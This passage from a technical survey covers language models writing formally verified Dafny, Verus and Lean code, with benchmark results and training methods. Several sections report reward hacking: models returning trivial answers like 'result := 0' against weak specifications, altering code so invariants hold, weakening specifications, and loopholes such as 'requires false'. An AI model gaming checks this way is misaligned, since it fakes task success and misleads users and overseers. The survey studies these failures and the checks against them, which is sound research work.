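The list [1, 1] represents 3 and [1] represents 1, so the result must represent 4, such as [0, 0, 1]. `Value` is a ghost function, which exists only for the verifier, so the running code can't call it. The model has to write an addition method and prove that its result has the correct value for lists of any length.

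A script inserts the model's answer only into the gaps for code and helper definitions, so the model cannot change the specification. The script also rejects shortcuts such as `assume`, which makes Dafny accept a claim without proof. After a failure, the model receives the errors and tries again. It has up to five attempts in total, or ten on the large-number tasks.

The researchers report success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean "using off-the-shelf LLMs". No single model reached any of these figures. Each is the share of tasks that at least one of nine models solved:

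| Model | Weights | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Closed | 67.5% | 24.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Closed | 66.9% | 16.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 66.1% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 64.6% | 19.9% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 55.0% | 24.1% | 10.9% |
| Grok Code | Closed | 53.0% | 15.5% | 4.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | Open | 42.0% | 16.6% | 1.6% |
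| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 38.2% | 9.8% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 36.2% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| At least one of the nine | | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

Running nine models and keeping any program Dafny accepts is a good method when the specification is fixed, but it can require generating 45 programs per task. The Dafny figures also cover only 2,334 of the 3,029 specifications, because the researchers excluded those that failed to compile or had formatting or quality problems.

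They suggest several reasons why models did better in Dafny than in Verus or Lean. Verus programs use Rust's machine integers, so the proof must also rule out overflow, and the translated specifications often mixed up Rust's types with mathematical ones. The Lean code that models have trained on is mostly mathematics, and people who write Lean proofs see the proof state constantly, while these models saw it only five times. DeepSeek V3.1 solved more than a third of the tasks in Dafny and almost none in Lean, so results in one language don't reliably predict results in another.

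### When the specification gives away the answer

Supplying a specification can make the coding easier as well. Another Dafny task is to count the numbers from a to b that are divisible by x. Its specification defines the count with a formula:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{b}{x} \right\rfloor - \left\lfloor \frac{a-1}{x} \right\rfloor$$

The formula, which has a separate case for a = 0, is in an ordinary function, not a ghost function, so a method may call it. The one-statement body `count := CountDivisibleInRange(a, b, x);` should therefore satisfy the specification. A model that started from the English request would have had to find the formula itself, or write a loop and prove an invariant about it, as in Magic Formula. The researchers used ghost functions to limit this kind of leak but acknowledge that some of it is unavoidable.

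Some of the supplied specifications are also wrong. The researchers read five successful answers for each language and source, and judged that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. In one Lean task, the model had to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification required that a number be in the result exactly when it is in the original list and occurs once in the result. An empty result satisfies this, because no number occurs in it even once, and a model returned the empty list. The model met the specification it was given, so the fault lies with the benchmark.

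### Adding the description back

The researchers tested whether adding a plain-English description to the formal specification helps models, but only on one source, Verina, which has 157 Dafny tasks. With the description, six of the nine models did worse and three did better. GPT-5 fell from 76.4% to 68.8%, GLM-4.5 rose from 50.9% to 51.6%, and the average fell by about two points. The researchers found no statistically significant improvement.

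That makes sense if the specification is complete, since the description then only repeats it. The result doesn't show that natural language is easy to formalize, because no model in this test had to formalize anything. Adding specification details to the description seems to help more. When Liu and colleagues added types, parameters and conditions to their descriptions, GPT-5.5's acceptance rate rose by seven points.

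### AxDafny

Breen and colleagues built a more elaborate system than the five-attempt loop and tried it on harder problems. AxDafny runs up to 20 rounds of the following steps:

1. A language model, the proposer, writes a complete Dafny file.
2. A script checks that every original `requires` and `ensures` clause is still present. It also rejects `assume` and three markers that make Dafny skip a proof or trust outside code.
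3. Dafny tries to verify the file. If it fails, it reports which claims it couldn't prove and where, sometimes with example values that break a claim.
4. A second language model call, the reviewer, looks for tricks that the script would miss, such as redefining a predicate so that it is always true.

Any objection goes back to the proposer, along with its previous reasoning, file and feedback word for word, and notes on all the earlier attempts. A separate call to the language model rewrites these notes after each round. They should help prevent the stalling seen in simpler repair loops, but Breen and colleagues didn't run AxDafny without them, so the notes' effect is unknown.

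The clause check requires only that the original clauses appear among the new ones, so a proposer can add others. Adding `requires false` to the main method, for example, would make Dafny accept any body. Catching this depends on the reviewer and on the benchmark's rule against changing the specification.

### Contest problems with specifications

For the main test, Breen and colleagues made LCB-Pro-Dafny, a set of 250 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench-Pro. Each comes with its English statement, a method signature and a formal specification. A language model helped to draft the specifications, and the team reviewed them by hand. An automated comparison with the English statements then flagged 14 for correction. One represented a choice of objects as a list but did not forbid choosing the same object twice. The team also tried programs that return a constant or an empty answer,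 and Dafny accepted none of them in the 234 cases where this test was possible. The specifications are therefore not vacuous, though they may still be incomplete.

| Difficulty | Problems | Verified by GPT-5.5 in one attempt | Verified by AxDafny | Of these, passed the contest tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 13 | 75 | 32 |
| Medium | 100 | 14 | 52 | 6 |
| Hard | 50 | 2 | 14 | Not reported |
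| All | 250 | 29 (11.6%) | 141 (56.4%) | |

AxDafny had up to 20 attempts and the baseline had one, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the feedback, the notes or the reviewer. A better comparison would have been 20 fresh attempts by GPT-5.5. The success rate did keep rising over many rounds, whereas on DafnyBench, where the code is already provided, most of the gains came in the first five rounds.

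Results also depended heavily on the language model. On the easy problems, the same system verified 86 with GPT-5.5 at the medium reasoning setting, 77 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 75 with GPT-5.5 at the low setting and 52 with Claude Opus 4.5. The main results appear to come from the low setting, because their score on the easy problems is the same, so the system could probably have scored above 56.4% at the time.

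### Correct but too slow

Breen and colleagues compiled the verified programs to Python and ran them on the original contest tests. Of the 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems, 38 passed. Another 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory. None failed for giving a wrong answer, as one would hope of verified programs, but the tests did not check the remaining answers of programs that ran out of time.

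Part of the reason is that the specifications don't include a speed requirement. For example, the simplest program for deciding whether any two numbers in a list add up to a target tries every pair, which means up to five billion pairs for a list of 100,000 numbers. Its invariants closely follow the specification, since they state that no pair checked so far has the right sum. A faster program goes through the list once and keeps a set of the numbers it has seen, but it needs a further invariant that connects the set to the list. If verifier acceptance is the only goal, the slow version is the better choice because it is easier to verify.

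Translating the programs to Python also lowered the pass rates, because Dafny's translated sets and maps run more slowly than Python's own. Faster replacements written by the team only partly solved this. The team doesn't report how many programs would have finished in time in a faster language, so it's unclear how much of the low pass rates is due to the translation rather than to inefficient algorithms.

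### DafnyBench

DafnyBench, which Loughridge and colleagues released in 2024, is the standard annotation benchmark. It has 782 verified programs, many of them from GitHub, with their assertions and loop invariants removed. The model must add enough annotations for Dafny to verify each program, without changing the specification, using `assume false`, or turning off verification.

In 2024 the best model, Claude 3 Opus, solved 68% of DafnyBench in a loop that returned the verifier's errors. The current best is AxDafny with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which verified 725 programs (92.7%). Breen and colleagues describe this as 6.5 percentage points above the strongest earlier result, the DafnyPro system's 86.2%. But Claude Opus 4.1 had reached 89.2% in 2025, when the Vericoding researchers reran DafnyBench with ten attempts per program, so the improvement is 3.5 points. The widely quoted rise "from 68% to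 96%" also comes from that rerun, and compares one model in 2024 with the combined successes of several in 2025.

Repeated attempts account for much of the progress. In a single attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68.5% and GPT-5.5 about 54%, no better than Claude 3 Opus had done with feedback two years earlier. Scores also depend a little on what models are allowed to add. When Breen and colleagues allowed helper lemmas as well as annotations, GPT-5.5's score at the medium setting rose from 88.9% to 92.0%.

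The Vericoding benchmark includes 443 tasks that its researchers made from DafnyBench programs by deleting the code as well. That allows a rough comparison of annotating existing code with writing code and annotations from scratch:

| Model | Weights | Annotations only | Code and annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Closed | 89.2% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 85.2% | 61.2% |
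| Grok Code | Closed | 82.1% | 52.8% |
| GLM-4.5 | Open | 81.6% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 75.3% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 73.8% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 72.0% | 63.9% |

All seven models did worse when they also had to write the code. They could have done better, because a model that writes its own code can choose a version that is easy to prove. The two open-weight models dropped 44 and 61 points, while the closed ones dropped 8 to 29. On this evidence, open-weight models in 2025 could annotate a finished program nearly as well as closed models but struggled to write one.

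The comparison has several weaknesses. Models had ten attempts at the annotation task and five at the other task, and the researchers split long files into smaller tasks. They ran GLM-4.5 on only 278 of the 782 annotation problems. GPT-5's annotation score is too low because its answers often hit the length limit. GLM-4.5 scored 20.3%, but it usually matched or beat DeepSeek on most other sources, so that run may have had a problem of its own. This makes DeepSeek's drop more reliable evidence than GLM-4.5's.

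Most benchmark programs are short, but closed models can now produce proofs for real software on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its researchers and Theorem, a formal-methods company, had Claude write security proofs about the compiled versions of 123 open-source libraries. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The specification required only that the program exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The guarantees cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of the processor and operating system (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). A library could meet this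 specification and still return wrong answers, so the achievement is almost entirely in writing the proofs rather than in formalizing what users want.

### Why the scores don't give an open-versus-closed gap

It is tempting to set these results beside those of Erfan and colleagues. Gemma 4-31B, an open-weight model, solved 91% of their problems, while AxDafny with a closed model verified 56.4% of its contest problems. Nobody should conclude that Gemma is better. The studies differ in almost everything that affects a score:

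| Study | What the model writes | Problems | Programs allowed per problem | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erfan and colleagues | Specification, code, annotations | 11 contest problems | At least 11 | 91% | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | Specification, code, annotations | 178 tutorial, benchmark and GitHub examples | About 5 | Not tested | 92% |
| *A benchmark for vericoding* | Code, annotations | 2,334 from mixed sources | 5 (10 for large numbers) | 42% | 67% |
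| Breen and colleagues | Code, annotations | 250 contest problems | 20 | Not tested | 56% |
| DafnyBench, 2025 rerun | Annotations | 782 programs | 10 | 82% | 89% |
| DafnyBench, AxDafny | Annotations | 782 programs | 20 | Not tested | 93% |

SkillForge, Liu and colleagues' system for GPT-5.5, scored 92%. The model drafts a specification, then writes code without being allowed to change that specification. SkillForge responds to each type of verifier error with a prompt designed for it. Gemma scored almost the same, but its score comes from 11 problems, and 62 of SkillForge's 178 examples have no loops. Gemma could also write an easy specification, whereas the specification was fixed in the last four rows of the table.

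Even for one model, the type of task doesn't predict the score. With a single attempt, GPT-5.5 solved about 54% of DafnyBench, where it writes the least. It verified 11.6% of LCB-Pro-Dafny, where it also writes the code, and 62.4% of Liu and colleagues' examples, where it writes everything. The whole-program task should be the hardest, but it has the highest score because its problems are much easier and Dafny accepts any specification that the program meets. Differences this large would hide any gap between open-weight and closed models.

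The Vericoding experiments compared closed and open-weight models fairly, using the same tasks, prompts and number of attempts. In Dafny, the best closed model beat the best open-weight one by 25 points. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, even though nearly a quarter of the tasks are near-duplicates of others. But the researchers tested seven closed models and only two open-weight ones, which gave the closed group more chances at a high score. Both open-weight models date from 2025, and neither is among the seven models that Erfan and colleagues tested.

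In a newer comparison that covers only Lean, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) ran ten models on 423 of the Vericoding tasks, with five attempts each and with reasoning before the answer switched off. GPT-5.4 solved the most, at 24.6%. The three open-weight models, GLM 5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 27B, solved between 1.7% and 4.3% and outscored four of the seven closed models.

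Yao then turned reasoning on for six of the closed models and also let them keep a history of their attempts and search Lean's mathematical library. With ten calls per task, GPT-5.4-mini rose from 0% to 36.6% and GPT-5.4 from 24.6% to 60.3%. With 50 calls, GPT-5.4 reached 95.0%. The open-weight models were not tested this way, although all three normally run with reasoning on, so the setup may account for much of their poor performance.

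Erfan and colleagues wrote a reference specification for each of their 60 problems, so those problems could be used for a proper test in Dafny. The test would run the same open-weight and closed models on each problem, once with the description alone and once with the specification added. This would measure the gap between open-weight and closed models and how much of it comes from writing specifications.

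## Training open-weight models to write Dafny

Erfan and colleagues tested their seven models as downloaded, but open weights also allow further training. Several teams have done this for Dafny, mostly with Alibaba's Qwen models. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Some gains are large, but the teams trained for different tasks, and only one measured how well a model wrote a whole program from a description.

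### Inventing programs to learn from

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability that the model gives to each token of a known good answer. For a prompt x and an answer with the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, training reduces the quantity

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the next token. The difficulty in Dafny is finding enough answers to imitate.

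Poesia, Henniger and colleagues (2026), in *FORMAL DISCO*, had language models invent the programs. Their system has three kinds of worker, all of them language models, which share a list of tasks:

1. An initiator reads the README file of a random GitHub project and up to two snippets of Dafny documentation, then writes a small program on a related theme, with a specification and proof.
2. If Dafny rejects the program, a fixer reads the errors and writes a patch. The system gives up on a program after three failed repairs.
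3. If Dafny accepts the program, an extender adds something to it, such as another method or lemma. The new version then goes to a fixer or back to an extender.

Building programs in small steps makes them longer. With Claude Opus 4.5 in every role, accepted programs averaged 268 lines, compared with 85 when a single agent wrote and repaired each program. The READMEs also make the programs more varied. Without them, the model repeatedly wrote textbook structures such as stacks and search trees, and the share of attempts that produced a verified program fell from 23.0% to 12.8%.

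Two Claude models wrote the first batch. Poesia and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5-Coder 32B on it, let Qwen run the system, and retrained it after each round. Because Qwen might drift towards easy programs if trained on every accepted one, they used only the most unusual third. They scored a program p on a feature f, such as the arrangement of its loops, by its surprisal, $-\log P_f(f(p))$, where $P_f(f(p))$ is the share of programs with the same value of that feature. In base 2, an arrangement found in half of the programs scores 1, and one found in only one program in 64 scores 6. After five rounds, Qwen did all three jobs at least as well as the Claude models had.

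The team then trained Qwen for two narrower tasks, using the invented programs with their annotations or lemma proofs removed, and tested it on human-written code from DafnyBench:

| Task | Attempts | Qwen before | Qwen after | Claude Opus 4.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotate a program (555 programs) | 16 | 19.5% | 40.4% | 41.4% |
| Prove a lemma (357 lemmas) | 1 | 4.5% | 25.5% | 61.6% |
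| Prove a lemma (357 lemmas) | 32 | 20.7% | 39.8% | 61.6% |

The trained Qwen needed 16 attempts at annotation to match one attempt by Claude. This can still be practical, since each attempt by a 32-billion-parameter model takes little compute and the verifier identifies the one that works, but Qwen is weaker on a single attempt. Part of that gap may come from the training format, because Claude reasoned before answering and Qwen's training examples contained no reasoning.

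Neither task requires the model to write a specification. Using this data to train a model to write whole programs would carry a risk, because the system keeps any unusual program that Dafny accepts, even if its specification requires very little of the code. The model could learn to write similarly weak specifications.

### Starting from solved contest problems

*ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) took more care over specifications. It started from about 12,800 programming contest problems with Python solutions and tests. For each problem, a language model first wrote a Dafny signature, a specification and test cases. The pipeline then locked these, and a model wrote the code and proof. That model could add postconditions but not remove any.

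Before fixing the specification, the pipeline uses Dafny to compare it with the tests. Suppose the task is to decide whether a string is a palindrome, and one test has the input "aba" and the answer true. Dafny should be able to prove that the specification allows true for "aba", and should not be able to prove that it also allows false. The second check is less reliable because Z3 may fail to find a proof that the wrong answer is allowed, in which case a weak specification can pass the check.

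Bakšys and colleagues added these checks after noticing that postconditions grew weaker over repeated rounds of error correction. This is direct evidence that a repair loop can weaken postconditions in a whole-program task, although they don't say how often it happened.

The pipeline produced 2,751 verified programs. It succeeded on 47% of the easy problems and about 20% of the hardest. Each program yielded several training examples, for a total of about 19,000. The tasks included writing the whole program from the description, writing only the specification, writing code for a given specification, and repairing a failed version.

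Training on these examples raised Qwen 2.5 7B Coder's score from 32.4% to 56.9% on DafnyBench, the annotation task, and from 15.8% to 65.8% on the whole-program exercises of Misu and colleagues.

The second result is the most relevant to turning requests into verified programs. It puts a small open-weight model at about the level of GPT-4 in 2024. With worked examples, GPT-4 had 64% of its programs accepted and 58% accepted with a strong specification. If the small model's 65.8% counts every accepted program, it should be compared with the 64%. Some of the 50-point gain may come from learning Dafny's syntax, since most of the failures Erfan and colleagues logged were syntax and type errors. Each exercise is only a sentence long, so the model may gain much less on contest problems.

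### Learning from a stronger model's attempts

*DafnyPro* covers only the annotation task. The system has a model rewrite the whole program with annotations, then strips the annotations and rejects the answer if the remaining code differs from the original. The check is needed because models do change the code. One replaced `b := a+1` with `b := a`, which made its invariant true. The system also deletes invariants that Dafny can't prove and retries without them, and it gives the model eight general hints. One hint is the assertion `a[..] == a[..a.Length]`, an obvious fact about arrays that often has to be stated explicitly for Dafny. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the hints added about 10 percentage points on DafnyBench and the deletions about 3.

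To train smaller models, the team collected 31,000 examples from Claude's runs. Many of them pair a failed attempt with correct annotations, and some explain Dafny's error messages in plain English. After training on these examples, Qwen2.5-7B reached 68% and Qwen3-14B reached 70%, compared with 86% for the full system with Claude.

Those three numbers come from slightly different tests. The Qwen models had five attempts at each of 197 programs kept out of the training data, while Claude had ten attempts at each of all 782. The Qwen models also ran inside the *DafnyPro* system, so they would probably score lower in a plain repair loop.

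The 70% result comes from using two versions of the 14B model together. The first version, trained only on correct annotations, made the first three attempts. The second, also trained on explained errors, made the last two. On its own, the second version did slightly worse than the first version on the first attempt but better after five, which suggests that training can teach a model to use Dafny's error messages.

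### Turning the verifier into a reward

Supervised training needs correct answers, but reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own answers, which Dafny can do automatically. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) gave a program 1 point if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but failed to verify, and 0 otherwise. A program also got 0 if it changed the specification or used a shortcut such as `assume false`.

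The training algorithm has to turn these points into changes to the model. The usual choice, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. If attempt i gets reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. Limiting the size of each update keeps one lucky group from changing the model too much.

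Suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which two verify, two only compile and four do neither. The mean reward is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.1)/8 = 0.275, and the standard deviation is 0.421.

| Outcome | Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifies | 2 | 1.0 | +1.72 |
| Compiles but doesn't verify | 2 | 0.1 | −0.42 |
| Doesn't compile | 4 | 0.0 | −0.65 |

The same program can get a very different advantage in another group. If only one of the eight attempts compiles and none verifies, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, more than the verified programs got above, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between rewards of 0.1 and 1. On problems that are too hard for it, the model therefore learns mainly to write code that compiles. This helps early in training, but Tan also saw the model settle on safe templates that compiled without solving the problem.

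When all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the only reward is for verifying, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is 99% for p = 0.5 but only 15% for p = 0.02. A model whose programs almost never verify has very little to learn from, which is why partial credit for compiling is tempting.

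### A rising score from weak specifications

Tan used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a given-specification task whose prompts also contained a plain-English description. The 618 training problems and 265 test problems came from the part of the Vericoding benchmark that its makers had translated from APPS, a collection of Python exercises. The average reward on the test problems rose from 2.2% to 58.1% at the best checkpoint, then fell to 53.9% while the reward on the training problems kept rising.

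These percentages are average rewards, which include credit for compiling. The starting score of 2.2% could mean that 22% of the programs compiled and none verified. The score of 58.1% means that between 53% and 58% of the programs verified, depending on how many of the others compiled, so the model had clearly learned to write programs that pass the verifier.

It had partly done so by exploiting weak specifications. In one problem, about packing cowbells into boxes, the only postcondition was `ensures result >= 0`, and the trained model's whole answer was `result := 0`. Dafny correctly accepted this, and the check for altered specifications didn't flag it because the model had left the specification unchanged. Other specifications contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

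It is unknown how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts. Tan found them by reading the answers to five test problems at each checkpoint, which is too few to estimate their effect. However, the answers became shorter and more similar during training, which would be expected if the model had found a few tricks that worked.

To get a cleaner set, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the Vericoding benchmark and kept the 1,149 whose specifications were reasonably faithful and neither gave the answer away nor made the task trivial. The filter kept only 196 of the 677 APPS tasks. On the filtered tasks, the 7B model's average reward peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. The drop from 58.1% doesn't measure exploitation alone, because the filter also removed easy problems with good specifications.

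The thesis then turns to multi-turn training, in which the model sees Dafny's errors and can try up to four times. Under these rules, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 5.4% of problems before training and 31.1% after. The thesis reports the improvement as a rise from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the 9.7% is the average reward of the 7B model on a single attempt.

Multi-turn training did little to improve the model's ability to repair failed programs. The reward for a solution fell by a quarter with each additional attempt, from 1 to 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42, which favoured getting the program right the first time. Of 90 successful runs on test problems, 87 succeeded on the first attempt and only three after a failure. In training runs that began with a failure, the model replaced its program with almost nothing about half the time. The model learned to write better first drafts, but a test that allows four attempts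 can show this only if it reports the results of each attempt separately.

### Rewarding stronger specifications

A model that writes its own specification can earn the reward even more easily, because it can make the specification weak. *Re:Form* reports this behavior in models trained to add specifications and annotations to Dafny code. When the reward depended only on compiling and verifying, the share of accepted programs rose during training while the quality of the specifications fell. The models were leaving out every clause that might be hard to prove.

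The team therefore added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the reference's precondition and postcondition, and $P'$ and $Q'$ the model's. Dafny has to prove two implications:

$$P \Rightarrow P' \qquad\text{and}\qquad P \Rightarrow (Q' \Rightarrow Q)$$

The first test checks that the model's version covers every input the reference covers. The second checks that, for those inputs, the model's version allows only outputs the reference also allows. For example, a reference for finding the largest number `m` in a non-empty list `a` requires that `m` be in the list and that no element be larger. A model that adds `requires |a| == 1` fails the first test, because the reference also covers longer lists. A model that guarantees only `m in a` fails the second.

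With this reward, the 14B model's acceptance rate on 300 unfamiliar programs rose from 8.3% after supervised training to 14.0%. The share with a specification at least as strong as the reference rose from 4.7% to 7.7%. The programs are long chains of functions. Claude, which had written the training specifications, had an acceptance rate of only 2.7% on these programs.

A weakness of this comparison is that the model gains nothing by doing better than the reference, which was itself written by a language model. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the comparison with tests. It runs the existing code on an input, changes the output to something the code would never return, and checks whether the model's specification rejects the changed output.

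Their main example is a method that returns the largest element m of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The first specification below requires a non-empty array and ensures that m is at least as large as every element. The second drops the precondition and also ensures that m is in the array whenever the array isn't empty.

| Input | Wrong output | First specification | Second specification |
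|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| [ ] | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

A specification earns 0.5 points for being readable, compiling and verifying, and up to 0.5 more for the share of wrong outputs it rejects. The first specification scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.625 and the second scores 0.875. Adding a clause about empty arrays would bring the second to 1, so the model can still raise its score. Trivial clauses such as `ensures true` reduce the total to zero.

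A method that searches a list for a name illustrates the difference between the two rewards. The reference specification requires that there be a match if the method returns true, but it doesn't restrict when the method may return false. A model trained with the implication reward added the condition that the method must return true if the first item matches. This made its specification stronger than the reference, so it got full marks, but the specification rejected only five of eight wrong outputs. The model trained with the test-based reward wrote the complete condition, which rejected all eight.

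Huang and colleagues compared both rewards on a 7B Qwen model, with eight attempts at each of 232 long programs:

| Model | Programs verified | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 11.2% | 21.4% |
| With the implication reward | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| With the test reward | 16.8% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.1, no extra training | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The 50% improvement in verification that the team reports is therefore a gain of 5.6 percentage points. The last column must include specifications that Dafny couldn't prove, because otherwise it would be no higher than the column before it. A smaller experiment shows why the reward needs both parts. When the reward gave no points for verifying, a 1.5B model rejected more wrong outputs than before, but fewer of its programs verified than with supervised training alone.

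### An agent that cannot change the specification

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the specification fixed and makes the reward more informative. The model works as an agent for up to 20 turns, during which it can run the verifier, execute its program, read the errors and submit more than one version.

The reward depends on how much of the proof succeeds. Before the model starts, the system counts what the problem requires it to prove in each category c, such as postconditions or array bounds. If the count is $N_c$ and $e_c$ of these proofs fail, the partial score is

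$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, r_c}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad r_c = \frac{\max(0,\, N_c - e_c)}{N_c}$$

When the model writes both code and annotations, postconditions have a weight $w_c$ of 1, and safety checks such as array bounds have a weight of 0.5. Suppose a problem has two postconditions and four safety checks, and one of each fails. The partial score is (1 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 3/4)/1.5, or about 0.58. Under an all-or-nothing reward, this attempt would score zero, the same as a program that didn't compile.

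A complete proof earns 2 more points. If the model changes the specification, it loses 1 point and forfeits the bonus, so a program that verifies only because the model weakened a postcondition scores at most 0, no better than failing without cheating. The model loses 3 points for telling Dafny to assume what it should prove. The counts are fixed in advance, so the model can't raise its score by adding trivial invariants.

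These are the results on DafnyBench programs kept out of training, before and after reinforcement learning:

| Model | Annotations only | Code and annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.5% → 22.6% | 13.9% → 27.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6% → 51.6% | 43.4% → 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.7% → 53.2% | 43.4% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.3% → 51.6% | 41.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67.4% → 76.7% | 66.1% → 93.5% |

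The largest model is one of the seven that Erfan and colleagues tested. After training, it wrote verified code for given specifications about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6 (92.7%) and a little less often than Claude Opus 4.7 (97.6%). It was still well behind both at annotating existing code, where Sonnet scored 90.7% and Opus scored 95.4%.

The trained model did better when it also had to write the code, partly because it can choose code that is easy to prove. A second copy of the model, trained only on annotations, also raised the score by rewriting the annotations of each submission. The system kept whichever version scored higher. Without the second copy the score was 88.7%, so most of the gain came from the model itself.

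Ma and colleagues also trained the 35B model with an all-or-nothing reward. It reached 71.0% on code and annotations, far below the 93.5% with partial credit. On annotations alone, the two rewards gave 75.2% and 76.7%, a difference of about two programs if the test set has around 125, as the percentages suggest. Partial credit therefore helped mainly when the model had to write both code and annotations, where complete success was harder to reach.

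Supervised training on the reference solutions lowered the model's score from 66.1% to 53.2%. Supervised training had helped the other teams, but they had started with weaker models. The reference solutions were also single, finished answers, whereas a model does well on the test by working through errors over many turns.

The team reports scores from the checkpoint that did best on the test programs, which makes them somewhat too high, as does choosing the best of five temperatures. A Dafny version of HumanEval avoids this problem because it played no part in training or in choosing the checkpoint. The 35B model's score on it rose from 67.9% to 92.4% with code and annotations.

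Holding the specification fixed stops a model from weakening it, but doesn't help if the specification was weak from the start. The cowbell solution would pass both integrity checks because it leaves the specification unchanged and makes no assumptions.

### Which gains carry over to natural-language requests

The table below shows the main results for open-weight models before and after training, sorted by task. The scores in different rows come from different problems and different numbers of attempts.

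| What the model receives | What it writes | Study | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Whole program | Bakšys and colleagues, 7B | 15.8% | 65.8% |
| Description and specification | Code, annotations | Tan, 30B | 5.4% | 31.1% |
| Specification | Code, annotations | Ma and colleagues, 35B | 66.1% | 93.5% |
| Specification and code | Annotations | Ma and colleagues, 35B | 67.4% | 76.7% |
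| Specification and code | Annotations | Bakšys and colleagues, 7B | 32.4% | 56.9% |
| Specification and code | Annotations | Poesia and colleagues, 32B | 19.5% | 40.4% |
| Code | Specification, annotations | *Re:Form*, 14B | 8.3% | 14.0% |
| Code | Specification, annotations | Huang and colleagues, 7B | 11.2% | 16.8% |

Only the first row measures the task that Erfan and colleagues set. Training on annotations or on code for given specifications should help with that task, because a model that writes valid Dafny and finds the right invariants can finish more programs, but it wouldn't make the model better at working out what a request means. The rewards can't be reused as they are for whole programs, since they rely on a specification that the model isn't allowed to edit.

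*Re:Form* and Huang and colleagues train models to write specifications, but these describe what a piece of code does, not what a user requested. If a user asks for the largest number and the code returns the smallest, the ideal answer in this task is an exact specification of the smallest number. To connect this skill to requests, *Re:Form* suggests having one model formalize the request and another formalize the code, then using Dafny to check whether the two specifications are equivalent. *Re:Form* implements only the step that formalizes the code.

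Developers could also keep the test reward of Huang and colleagues but take the correct outputs from the problem instead of the code. The contest problems that Bakšys and colleagues used already come with correct outputs, as do the uDebug tests for NL2VC-60. A specification would then earn points for accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones, and a model that misread the request would lose points even if its program verified. None of these teams has trained a model this way.
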